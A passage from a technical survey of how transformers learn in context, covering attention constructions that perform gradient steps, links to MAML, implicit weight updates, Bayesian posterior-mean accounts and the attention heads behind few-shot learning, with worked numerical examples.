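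In their experiments, training found solutions of roughly the predicted depth. They trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 permutations of five objects, labeling each position with the combined result of the permutations so far. In networks with 6 to 24 layers, doubling the length they could handle took about 4.8 more layers, compared with four in the theoretical construction. In networks with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations to that length.

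### Reasoning tokens

A language model can also gain steps by writing intermediate results before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Each generated token is added to the input, and the network runs again on the longer input. A few such tokens add little computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of intermediate tokens grows only logarithmically with the input length, although the same number of loops would take it outside TC⁰.

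Long chains of reasoning tokens extend what a transformer can compute. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues that a constant-depth transformer can use T reasoning tokens to simulate any circuit with T gates. Looping is more limited when the number of loops grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. With that many loops and enough blank tokens, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves, transformers solve exactly the problems that have fast parallel algorithms. Most complexity theorists believe this excludes some problems that have efficient step-by-step algorithms. A transformer can solve those problems with reasoning tokens, but it has to produce the tokens one after another, whereas each loop processes the whole input in parallel.

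Loops and tokens can also replace each other. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a transformer that simulates any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With L loops per token, it needs only 1/L as many tokens and 1/L of the context window. The proof assumes that the model's memory starts with the right values. Zhou and Lu conjecture that these hidden steps would be hard to learn from ordinary pretraining, because the loss measures only every L-th state of the computation.

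A model can carry out gradient descent by writing reasoning tokens. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a single attention layer without softmax that has to recover the d weights of a linear function from examples. If the layer must answer at once, it can do no better than one gradient step, which leaves a large error when the number of examples is close to d. If it can first write down its estimate and read it back in repeatedly, a number of steps proportional to log d brings the error close to zero. In the line example, a network of this kind would write 2.5, then 2.75, then 2.875.

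Huang and colleagues also prove that training reaches this solution. They simplify the problem by starting the weights in a special form and training on the correct intermediate estimates, which they compute by gradient descent, so the layer learns a procedure whose steps are already in its training data. The trained layer can take more steps than it was trained on, as MAML can.

They prove a similar advantage for looped layers, and experiments on a related problem are consistent with this. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains looped transformers from scratch to recover the 20 weights of a classifier from 60 examples. Among models with 5, 10 and 20 layers, the deeper ones reached a lower loss and did so faster.

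But extra steps don't help with every task distribution. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) compare shallow and deep transformers that are allowed to extract the same total amount of information from the examples. If the unknown weights of a linear function follow a Gaussian distribution, one layer does as well as many, because the results of earlier measurements don't change which measurements are best to take next. Depth helps when the possible weights form a tree, because an early layer can find the right branch and later layers can examine only that branch.

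Expressive power therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods. With enough layers or steps, and a loss that reveals the label, each can approximate any order-independent procedure that the other carries out. They can still differ in how large a network they need and in which procedure training finds. So Finn and Levine also tested both kinds of learner on shifted tasks, and Wu and colleagues examined which learning procedures their transformers had acquired.

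## Is in-context learning gradient descent inside the forward pass?

The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent can mean three things. The weakest version is that some setting of a transformer's weights makes its forward pass carry out gradient steps, which has been proved. A stronger version is that training on regression tasks finds such weights. This holds for a single attention layer without softmax, while deeper stacks of these layers learn an improved form of gradient descent. The strongest version is that language models pretrained on ordinary text learn from prompts in this way, and the evidence for it is poor. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that results on small networks trained for regression can't support claims about language models.

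### Attention matrices that perform a gradient step

The line example showed that a weighted sum over the examples can give the same answer as a gradient step. von Oswald and colleagues found attention matrices that compute this sum. Each token holds an input and its label side by side, as (x, y). Let W₀ be the starting weights of a linear model, η the step size, N the number of examples and I an identity matrix. With a semicolon between the rows, the matrices are

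keys and attention queries: W_K = W_Q = (I 0 ; 0 0)

values: W_V = (0 0 ; W₀ −I)

output scaling: P = (η/N) I

W_K and W_Q keep a token's input and delete its label, so the dot products compare inputs with inputs. W_V turns a token into the starting model's error on that example, W₀x − y. P multiplies the result by the step size and divides it by the number of examples.

In the line example, W₀ is 2, η is 0.2 and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). The query enters as (4, −8), with the negative of the starting prediction in place of the label. The values are 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 6 = −2, and the dot products with the query are 4 and 8. The layer adds 0.1 × (−1 × 4 − 2 × 8) = −2 to the −8, which gives −10, and a final change of sign gives the new prediction, 10. The layer also changes the examples' labels so that another layer can take the next step.

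Unlike an ordinary transformer, the construction has no softmax, and its query token can't serve as a key or value unless W₀ is close to zero. It also needs each input and its label in one token, whereas in text they are usually separate. An extra attention layer can use position information to copy each label into the same token as its input. von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens to see whether it would learn to do this. The network matched one gradient step, not two, and needed about ten times as much training as with combined tokens. Just before its loss fell, the first layer's output at each token had become very sensitive to the neighbouring token, as it would if the layer had learned to copy. They couldn't train this network without a softmax in the first layer.

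### What training finds in a single layer

To test whether training leads to these matrices, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax on random linear tasks with ten input dimensions, ten examples and no noise. They compared it with one gradient step from zero, using the best step size they found over 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. Both got worse at the same rate when the inputs were larger than in training.

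Different procedures can make similar predictions, so the researchers also examined the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the products of the trained matrices looked the same as those in the construction. A network whose weights were the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. For this small network, the evidence therefore covers how the predictions are computed as well as the predictions themselves.

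Two groups later proved that one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on random linear tasks. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied noisy labels, for which the best possible predictor is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). But ridge regression requires a matrix inverse, and a linear attention layer can only multiply and add. In the line example, least squares gets the slope of 3 by dividing the sum of xy (15) by the sum of x² (5). The layer can't divide by a number it computes from the examples, so it can only multiply the 15 by a constant stored in its weights. The optimal constant is the step size that works best on average over the training tasks.

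The layer therefore performs a gradient step because its architecture doesn't allow a better method. Another result of Mahankali and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced the linear tasks with nonlinear ones, such as predicting the outputs of a randomly weighted neural network of any depth, the optimal layer still performed one gradient step for linear regression.

The other proof, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), covers inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The optimal layer then uses a separate step size for each direction, which is a form of preconditioned gradient descent. For a direction in which the inputs have variance λᵢ, and for n examples, the step size is

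1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

With variances of 1 and 9 and very many examples, the step sizes are close to 1 and 0.11, the inverses of the variances. With ten examples they fall to about 0.48 and 0.09, because the second term shrinks the steps when there is little data. So the weights store information about both the training inputs and the length of the training prompts.

These proofs identify the optimum but don't show that training reaches it. Mahankali and colleagues describe concurrent work proving that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the optimum for one linear attention layer.

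### A learned initialisation, as in MAML

The proofs above assume that the task weights average to zero. The best starting point for the inner step is then also zero, so there is no useful initialisation to learn. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) studies tasks whose weights have a non-zero average, the kind of shared structure that MAML stores in its initialisation.

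An attention layer alone can't make full use of such an average. The construction above assumed that the query token already held the starting prediction. If the token enters as (4, 0) instead, the layer outputs only the correction, 2, without the starting prediction of 8. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the feedforward part of a transformer layer. For the proof they use an MLP without nonlinearities and call the combination of attention and MLP a linear transformer block.

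The MLP can store the starting weights, β, so no token has to contain the starting prediction in advance. In the line example, where β is 2, the attention layer changes the query token from (4, 0) to (2, 6). The MLP then multiplies the first number by β and adds the second, which gives 2 × 2 + 6 = 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every optimal block computes the same function of the examples and query x:

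prediction = (β* − Γ* (1/M) Σᵢ (β* · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ) · x

Here M is the number of examples, β* is the average of the task weights and Γ* is a matrix of step sizes. The formula is one gradient step from a learned initialisation, which makes it the closest formal link between in-context learning and MAML. Suppose MAML adapts a linear model with one inner step and also learns a matrix of step sizes. Its outer loop then minimises the same expected error over the same β and Γ, so at the optimum the two methods have the same learner function. MAML stores β* as the initial weights of the model it adapts, while the transformer block stores it in its MLP.

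The result describes the best possible block. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds β* and Γ* when it trains these two quantities directly, but their proof doesn't extend to the separate matrices of a full block.

They also tested whether MLPs matter in a more realistic network by training and testing a six-layer GPT-2 model with and without its MLP layers. The tasks had 20 input dimensions, 40 examples and no noise, and the comparison covered two different averages of the task weights.

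| Average of each task weight | Loss with MLP layers | Loss without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 8.871 |

For comparison, a predictor that ignored the examples and used the average task weights would have a mean squared error of 20. The network without MLPs does better, so it learns from the examples, but it is far less accurate than the full network.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 performs one gradient step. The best single step from the average would leave an error of about 6.9 on these tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula. The full network's loss is only 0.013, so its six layers must do something more effective.

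The link to MAML also extends to some nonlinear tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a small transformer on sine waves. It had an MLP that computed features, followed by one linear attention layer. They compared it with a network of the same kind in which an actual gradient step adapted the output layer, much like MAML restricted to its last layer. The two networks learned nearly the same starting function and adapted it in nearly the same way.

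### Deeper networks and second-order methods

Trained stacks of linear attention layers generally outperform the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent they call GD++ describes the trained layers much better. Before each step, GD++ multiplies every input by I − γXXᵀ, where X contains the current examples' inputs and γ is a learned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples' inputs are largest.

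The transformation is meant to even out the curvature of the loss. Suppose XXᵀ has the values 1 and 9 along two directions. A step size small enough for the steep direction is too small for the flat one. With γ = 0.08, the transformation changes the values to about 0.85 and 0.71, so one step size suits both directions.

GD++ matched a network that applied the same layer twice, and the trained weights again agreed with a construction. It also matched the predictions of a network with five different layers, once the step size and γ could vary by layer. But averaging the five-layer network's trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence for that network is mainly about its behaviour.

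GD++ is related to Newton's method, a second-order method that divides the gradient by the curvature. In the line example, Newton's method gives the step size of 0.4 that reaches the slope of 3 in one step. GD++ also uses the curvature of the current examples, but it doesn't compute an inverse.

Ahn and colleagues studied the critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero or can be made arbitrarily small. For linear attention stacks of any depth, they found critical points at which the model performs gradient descent preconditioned by the inverse covariance of the inputs. This resembles Newton's method when there are many examples. With fewer restrictions on the weights, they found a critical point at which the model's algorithm reduces to GD++ if the inputs vary equally in all directions. In experiments with three layers, training produced weights with the predicted structure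 and a loss close to zero. The critical points may therefore be global optima, but Ahn and colleagues don't prove this.

A stored preconditioner describes the average curvature of the training tasks, so it will be wrong for a task whose inputs vary differently. Newton's method instead computes the curvature from the new examples. GD++ combines a stored setting, γ, with a matrix computed from the examples.

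It is hard to tell from a deep network's predictions alone which method it uses. On noiseless tasks with enough examples, gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method all approach the least-squares answer. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work by another group that found behaviour like gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones behaved like least squares. A large network could reach the least-squares answer by any of these three methods.

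The softmax also makes the match with gradient descent less exact. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax layer to match one gradient step, even after tuning. For small dot products, the softmax adds an almost constant amount to each example's share. Subtracting one attention head's output from another's can roughly cancel this amount. Deeper networks with softmax and normalisation still resembled the construction, but less closely than linear ones.

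### Tests on a pretrained language model

All of these networks trained on sequences of examples followed by a query, and the sequences came from the same family of tasks as the test. Language models train on text that rarely has this form, so Shen and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023.

They first compared LLaMA-7B's weights with the construction. Applied literally, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because only the products of the matrices affect the output. Rotating all the keys and queries together would leave every dot product unchanged but fill the matrices with non-zero entries.

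Order sensitivity is stronger evidence against equivalence with gradient descent. If in-context learning were equivalent to some algorithm, changing the order of the examples would affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent ignores order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a news classification dataset, in ten different orders. The output probabilities changed with the order, and they changed much more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two optimisers that can depend on the order.

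This rules out exact equivalence between in-context learning in LLaMA-7B and full-batch gradient descent. The two could still be approximately equivalent, because a language model's mask would make even the gradient-descent construction depend on order. Suppose the second label in the line example were 7 instead of 6. Two masked layers would predict 12.44 if the example with input 1 came first and 12.36 if it came second, because they can't use the later example to correct the earlier one's label. But the mask doesn't explain why LLaMA-7B was so much more sensitive to order than the sequential optimisers were.

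Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning on four text classification datasets, using one to eight examples. They either put the examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for up to 200 passes, with several learning rates. In some runs they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, because the implicit model might be there according to the theory. The two methods differed in accuracy and in the ten tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the outputs less than switching to fine-tuning did.

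Low agreement on likely tokens doesn't prove that in-context learning and gradient descent are different mechanisms, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also agreed little with one another.

Shen and colleagues also could not test every part of the model that might act as an implicit learner, because there are too many possible subsets of weights. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their results count against the literal claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning on its examples. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that some layers do something like gradient descent on internal features for some tasks, but they give it little direct support.

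### Writing the context as a weight update

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a context has the same effect on a transformer layer as a small change to the layer's MLP weights. This equivalence is exact and also holds for large language models, and another line of research starts from it.

Let a be the attention output at the query token when there is no context, and a + δ the output with the context. The MLP first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Without the context, a changed matrix W + ΔW gives the same result if

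(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

This simplifies to ΔW a = Wδ. Many matrices satisfy the equation, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The update is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one however long the context is. It has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a.

For example, let W be the single row (2, 1), with a = (3, 4) and δ = (1, 2). With the context, the MLP computes 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14. The formula gives ΔW = (0.48, 0.64), and the changed weights (2.48, 1.64) applied to (3, 4) also give 14. Standard transformers have connections that carry the attention output around the MLP, so they also need a change to a bias. With both changes, Dherin and colleagues reproduced the outputs of a ten-layer network trained on linear regression to within about one part in a million.

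The equation for this implicit update holds for any context, including one without examples, and for any weights, including random ones. It also holds if a recurrent layer replaces attention. The existence of such an update therefore can't show that a model has learned to learn.

They also write the updates as gradient descent. As the context grows one token at a time, the equivalent weights form a sequence W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each update is a gradient step on a loss that is linear in the weights, with a different loss for each token.

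Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additive updates has this form. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so we can always choose one that produces the required change. For example, a weight might move arbitrarily from 2 to 7 and then to −1. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −5w and the second is a gradient step on the loss 8w. Calling these updates gradient descent therefore explains something only if the losses measure errors on the task.

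The implicit updates match gradient descent in one special case. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues recover one gradient step on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. For softmax attention, they rely on an experiment that compares the implicit updates of a transformer trained on linear regression with the updates from fine-tuning its MLP on the same examples. The two kinds of update reduced the test loss similarly and pointed in similar directions.

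When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit updates remained unstable as the context grew, whereas those of the attention network shrank towards zero. Unlike the equation, this result could have turned out differently. But the experiment used a network trained on regression, so it supports the claim more strongly for such networks than for language models.

Later work extends the equation to more realistic models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) derive it for every token position and every layer of a common transformer design, and check it on small regression networks. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) cover the designs of Gemma, Llama and Falcon, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token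 through only some of their MLPs.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested the updates on Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. They asked the model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights. At high numerical precision, the changed model's most likely token matched the original's at every step. At lower precision, the two matched on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%. The test confirms that the algebra holds in a modern language model, but Goldwaser and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the model runs this learning algorithm.

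### A separate update for each query

MAML adapts once per task and uses the same adapted weights for every query. An implicit update generally has to be recomputed for each new query, because both a and δ in Dherin and colleagues' formula depend on the query. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weights for each token of the forecast. Their procedure also runs the original model with the full context first, so it doesn't save any computation.

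Dherin and colleagues looked for a single update that works approximately for many queries. They calculated the exact update for each sample query, then used least squares to find the fixed matrix that best reproduced the effects of those updates. In a one-layer regression network, the error on new queries fell as the number of sample queries rose from 1 to 100.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied this method to the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, the smallest that Goldwaser and colleagues used. They compared the original model, with the task instruction in its prompt, to a changed model without the instruction.

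| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The method needed only ten examples to match the original model on addition. It could also store invented dictionaries in the weights. Its accuracy was 100% for dictionaries with four entries and 91% for those with 32, while the original model scored 100% with the dictionary in its prompt. Accuracy fell sharply when the questions used a different template from the one used to calculate the update. A fixed update can therefore replace a prompt for some tasks, but it loses part of the prompt's effect on others.

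## What must the weights contain if no gradient is computed at test time?

In the line example, a forward-pass learner had to store the starting weight, the step size and the update rule in its weights to reproduce MAML's gradient step. The table lists six things that any few-shot learner needs.

| What the learner needs | Where MAML gets it | Evidence that trained forward-pass learners hold it |
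|---|---|---|
| A prior | The initialisation, plus the limit on how far a few steps can move from it | With few examples, predictions follow the mix of training tasks as Bayes' rule requires |
| An inner objective | A loss that a person wrote | Only indirect: the predictions match the minimum of a known loss |
| An update rule with its step size or regularisation | Gradient descent, with settings that a person chose or the outer loop learned | The strength of regularisation matches the noise in the training tasks |
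| Storage for what the examples have shown | The adapted weights | Researchers can recover counts, totals and estimates from the activations |
| A way to tell which kind of task this is | The user, who keeps each task's examples apart and picks a suitable loss; the gradient does the rest | Some attention heads in language models output a vector that stands for the task |
| A read-out for the query | A forward pass through the adapted weights | Attention can find the stored example that matches a query |

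### Why squared error leads to the posterior mean

The outer loop doesn't need a separate objective to learn a prior. Suppose it minimises the squared error averaged over tasks, and take one set of examples D and one query x. Many tasks could have produced D, and they give the query different labels y. If the network outputs p, its average squared error over these cases is

E[(y − p)² | D, x] = Var(y | D, x) + (E[y | D, x] − p)²

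E and Var are the average and variance over the cases with these examples and this query. The network can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if p equals the average label, E[y | D, x]. This holds for every D and x that training can produce, so the best learner function outputs the average label for each of them.

This average is the Bayesian posterior mean. Bayes' rule weights each task in proportion to how common it is multiplied by how probable it makes the examples. Random sampling in the outer loop has the same effect, so the network only has to fit the data. Common tasks come up more often, and tasks that readily produce D account for most of the cases where D appears. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such training data as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

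For lines through the origin, the posterior mean has a simple formula. Let the slopes in training follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and let the labels have normal noise with variance σ². Then

ŵ = (σ²m + τ² Σxy) / (σ² + τ² Σx²)

With m = 2 and both variances equal to 1, the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) give Σxy = 15 and Σx² = 5. The estimate is 17/6, about 2.83, and the prediction for the query x = 4 is 11.33. The estimate is below 3, the slope that fits both examples perfectly, because slopes closer to 2 are more common and noise could have produced the fit.

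One gradient step of size 0.2 gave 2.5, which would be the Bayesian answer if the noise variance were 5. A step of size 1/3 gives exactly 17/6. The step size therefore encodes an assumption about noise, so part of MAML's prior is in its inner-loop settings. The best step size also depends on the inputs. It would have been 2/3 if both inputs had been 1. A fixed step size can't be best for both sets of inputs, whereas a network that computes the formula adjusts to them.

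*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that explicit parameter changes and implicit adaptation to context give the same estimator when the loss is squared, the output layer is linear and the features are fixed. That estimator is kernel ridge regression, which is regularised least squares on features of the input and context.

The outer loop's loss also determines which summary of the posterior the network outputs. Suppose the examples leave a 60% chance that the answer is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 6. A network trained on squared error should output the mean, 3, and one trained on absolute error should output the median, 1. But neither network needs to represent a loss internally. The formula for ŵ minimises a penalised squared error without ever computing it. This is why the evidence for an inner objective comes only from behaviour. (Who controls that objective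 is a separate question.)

### Priors written as task generators

The derivation identifies the best learner function but doesn't show that training finds it. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the derivation into a training method and tested it. They write the prior by hand as a program that generates tasks. They then repeatedly generate a dataset, hide some of its labels and train a transformer to predict those labels from the rest of the data. They call the trained model a prior-data fitted network.

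These networks output a distribution q over labels and train on the log loss, −log q(y | x, D), where y is the correct label. Müller and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when q equals the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of all the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's probability given the examples.

They first tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions with an exact formula for the posterior. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made the settings of the process unknown, which left no exact formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations, and it was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, excluding its training time. Since the architecture and training method can stay the same while the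 task generator changes, the prior in the weights must come from the generated tasks.

A close match between the transformer and the exact Bayesian estimator proves less if both are close to the truth anyway. *Universal priors* (2026) therefore selects small sets of candidate priors on which the Bayesian estimator performs noticeably worse than it could. The transformer's estimates differed from the Bayesian estimates by much less than this shortfall, so the transformer shared the Bayesian estimator's mistakes.

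*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) extends the approach from labels to the unknown parameters. According to the summary in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the trained transformers often matched or came close to fully Bayesian methods on synthetic and real datasets.

### Sufficient statistics in the activations

The formula for ŵ uses the examples only through the totals Σxy and Σx². These totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning they keep everything in the data that matters for later predictions. If a third example (3, 8) arrives, the totals rise from 15 and 5 to 39 and 14, and the estimate becomes 41/15, or about 2.73. The learner can then keep only the totals and discard all three examples.

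Ortega and colleagues argue that a well-trained recurrent network must store such a summary in its activations. The activations are its only record of earlier observations, so it can predict optimally only if they contain everything relevant from the past. Their example is a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in t tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(t + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same state. The researchers trained an LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid that closely resembled the theoretical one, which has one point for each pair of head and tail counts.

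In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared meta-trained LSTMs with Bayes-optimal solutions on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit problems. Their behaviour was virtually indistinguishable. To compare internal states, the researchers trained one small network to translate the LSTM's states into the Bayesian sufficient statistics and another to do the reverse. Translating the LSTM's states into the statistics preserved the outputs almost perfectly, but translating the statistics into LSTM states didn't always. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores more than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts but may lead to different LSTM states, and a network that receives only the counts must produce the same state for both.

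Untrained LSTMs often did about as well as trained ones when the researchers compared only the states. A large random network is likely to turn each input history into a different state, from which a translator can compute the counts. Recovering a statistic from the activations is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use it. The trained LSTM's outputs also matched after translation, which is a stronger result.

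The agreement on bandits is compatible with the earlier finding that RL² fell short of the Gittins index with 50 machines. Mikulik and colleagues expect Bayes-optimal behaviour only when the network can represent the optimal strategy and training converges to it.

### Regularisation, update rules and intermediate results

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, looked for the update rule in transformers trained on linear regression. For their zero-mean task weights, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the task weights. They varied both variances, and in every setting the ridge penalty that best matched the network's predictions was the Bayesian one, so training had set the strength of regularisation correctly.

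They also tested networks on noiseless eight-dimensional tasks. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The networks' predictions matched those of the shortest such vector, as expected with a prior centred on zero.

The update rule depended on the network's size. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares, which is the Bayesian answer for tasks without noise. A network that learns in its forward pass can therefore use an inferior rule because it is too small to implement a better one.

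Akyürek and colleagues looked for intermediate results in a frozen, trained transformer using probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. On four-dimensional tasks, the probes could recover the equivalent of Σxy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. A program that solved the regression would compute them in the same order.

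Two checks suggest that the probes found these quantities in the network rather than doing the calculation themselves. The probes did badly on the input layer, where the raw examples were available. They also recovered Σxy much less well from a control network whose task never changed, and which therefore did not need to compute it. Neither check shows that the network used these quantities to make its predictions.

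### A fixed-size state or all the examples

For a line, the sufficient statistic is two numbers. For regression with d inputs, it is d(d + 3)/2 numbers, or 230 when d is 20. Each example is then 21 numbers, so ten examples take slightly less space than the statistic, while 40 take more than three times as much. Some tasks have no compact summary. If the examples pair random cues with random targets, any pair the learner discards may be the one needed to answer the next query.

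*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared architectures on three tasks with different storage needs. In the first, each sequence follows a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, so the learner has to rule out outputs already used. In the second, a hidden state changes at random and the learner must keep updating the probability of each state. In the third, the learner sees 16 random cue–target pairs and must then give the targets of three cues. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference in uncertainty, in bits, between the network's predictions and the exact posterior. Mamba is a recurrent design with a fixed-size state whose update depends on the input.

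| Task | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out used outputs (error) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Tracking a hidden state (error) | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.411 |
| Recalling a cue's target (accuracy) | 100% | 97.8% | 0.5% |

A fixed-size state was enough for the first task, and Mamba did best on the second. On the third, the transformer succeeded because attention keeps every pair available and can compare the query's cue with each one. Mamba needed 2.5 times as much training and still made some errors, while the LSTM performed at chance.

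The LSTM failed because training didn't find a way to store and retrieve the pairs, not because its state was too small. With 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets, 16 pairs contain at most 256 bits of information, which would fit easily into a state of 128 numbers. Any fixed-size state will eventually run out of space if the number of pairs keeps growing, but this experiment didn't reach that point.

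### Identifying the task in a language model

Bayes' rule also describes how a learner could tell which kind of task a prompt contains. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an account by Xie and colleagues in which a language model's prediction is an average over concepts learned in pretraining, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. In the earlier prompts, "blue" names either a mood or a colour. If each example is nine times as probable under the mood task as under the colour task, two examples turn even odds into 81 to 1 in favour of the mood task.

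Nobody can compute the exact posterior for natural text, so researchers instead examine parts of the model. Each attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and two types of head may explain in-context learning.

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence "red 7 blue 4 red", it attends to the 7, which makes 7 a more likely continuation. This is a simple form of storage and read-out, but a head that does only this can't handle a query that hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt.

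Function-vector heads output a vector that represents the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the original experiment by Todd and colleagues on GPT-J and other models. They summed the outputs of a few heads on prompts for one task, then added this vector to the activations of an unrelated prompt. The model performed the task without seeing any examples of it. The vector also works for new queries, so in a task such as naming capitals it doesn't have to contain the answers, which the model's weights can provide.

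Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads intact when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy.

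Earlier work credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because it used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure in the models with at least 345 million weights. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

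*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a closer connection between induction heads and function vectors. It describes symbolic induction heads, which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and finds that their outputs can act as function vectors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how several examples combine into one function vector, mainly in the two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. They restricted attention so that the final token could draw on only one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full prompt's vector (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925). Adding the sum to a prompt without examples also produced most of the full vector's effect. This doesn't favour gradient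 descent over Bayesian inference, or the reverse, because a gradient step and Bayes' rule in logarithmic form both add up contributions from the examples.

A second experiment is more informative about how the model identifies tasks. Wang and colleagues mixed examples that fit only one task with twice as many that fit several, such as a word already in capitals, which fits both "capitalise" and "copy". The function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, and this preference grew when the examples could draw on earlier ones. Bayes' rule also gives little weight to an example that is about equally probable under every candidate task. When they swapped the keys of the two kinds of example, the preference disappeared or changed accordingly, so the keys helped cause it.

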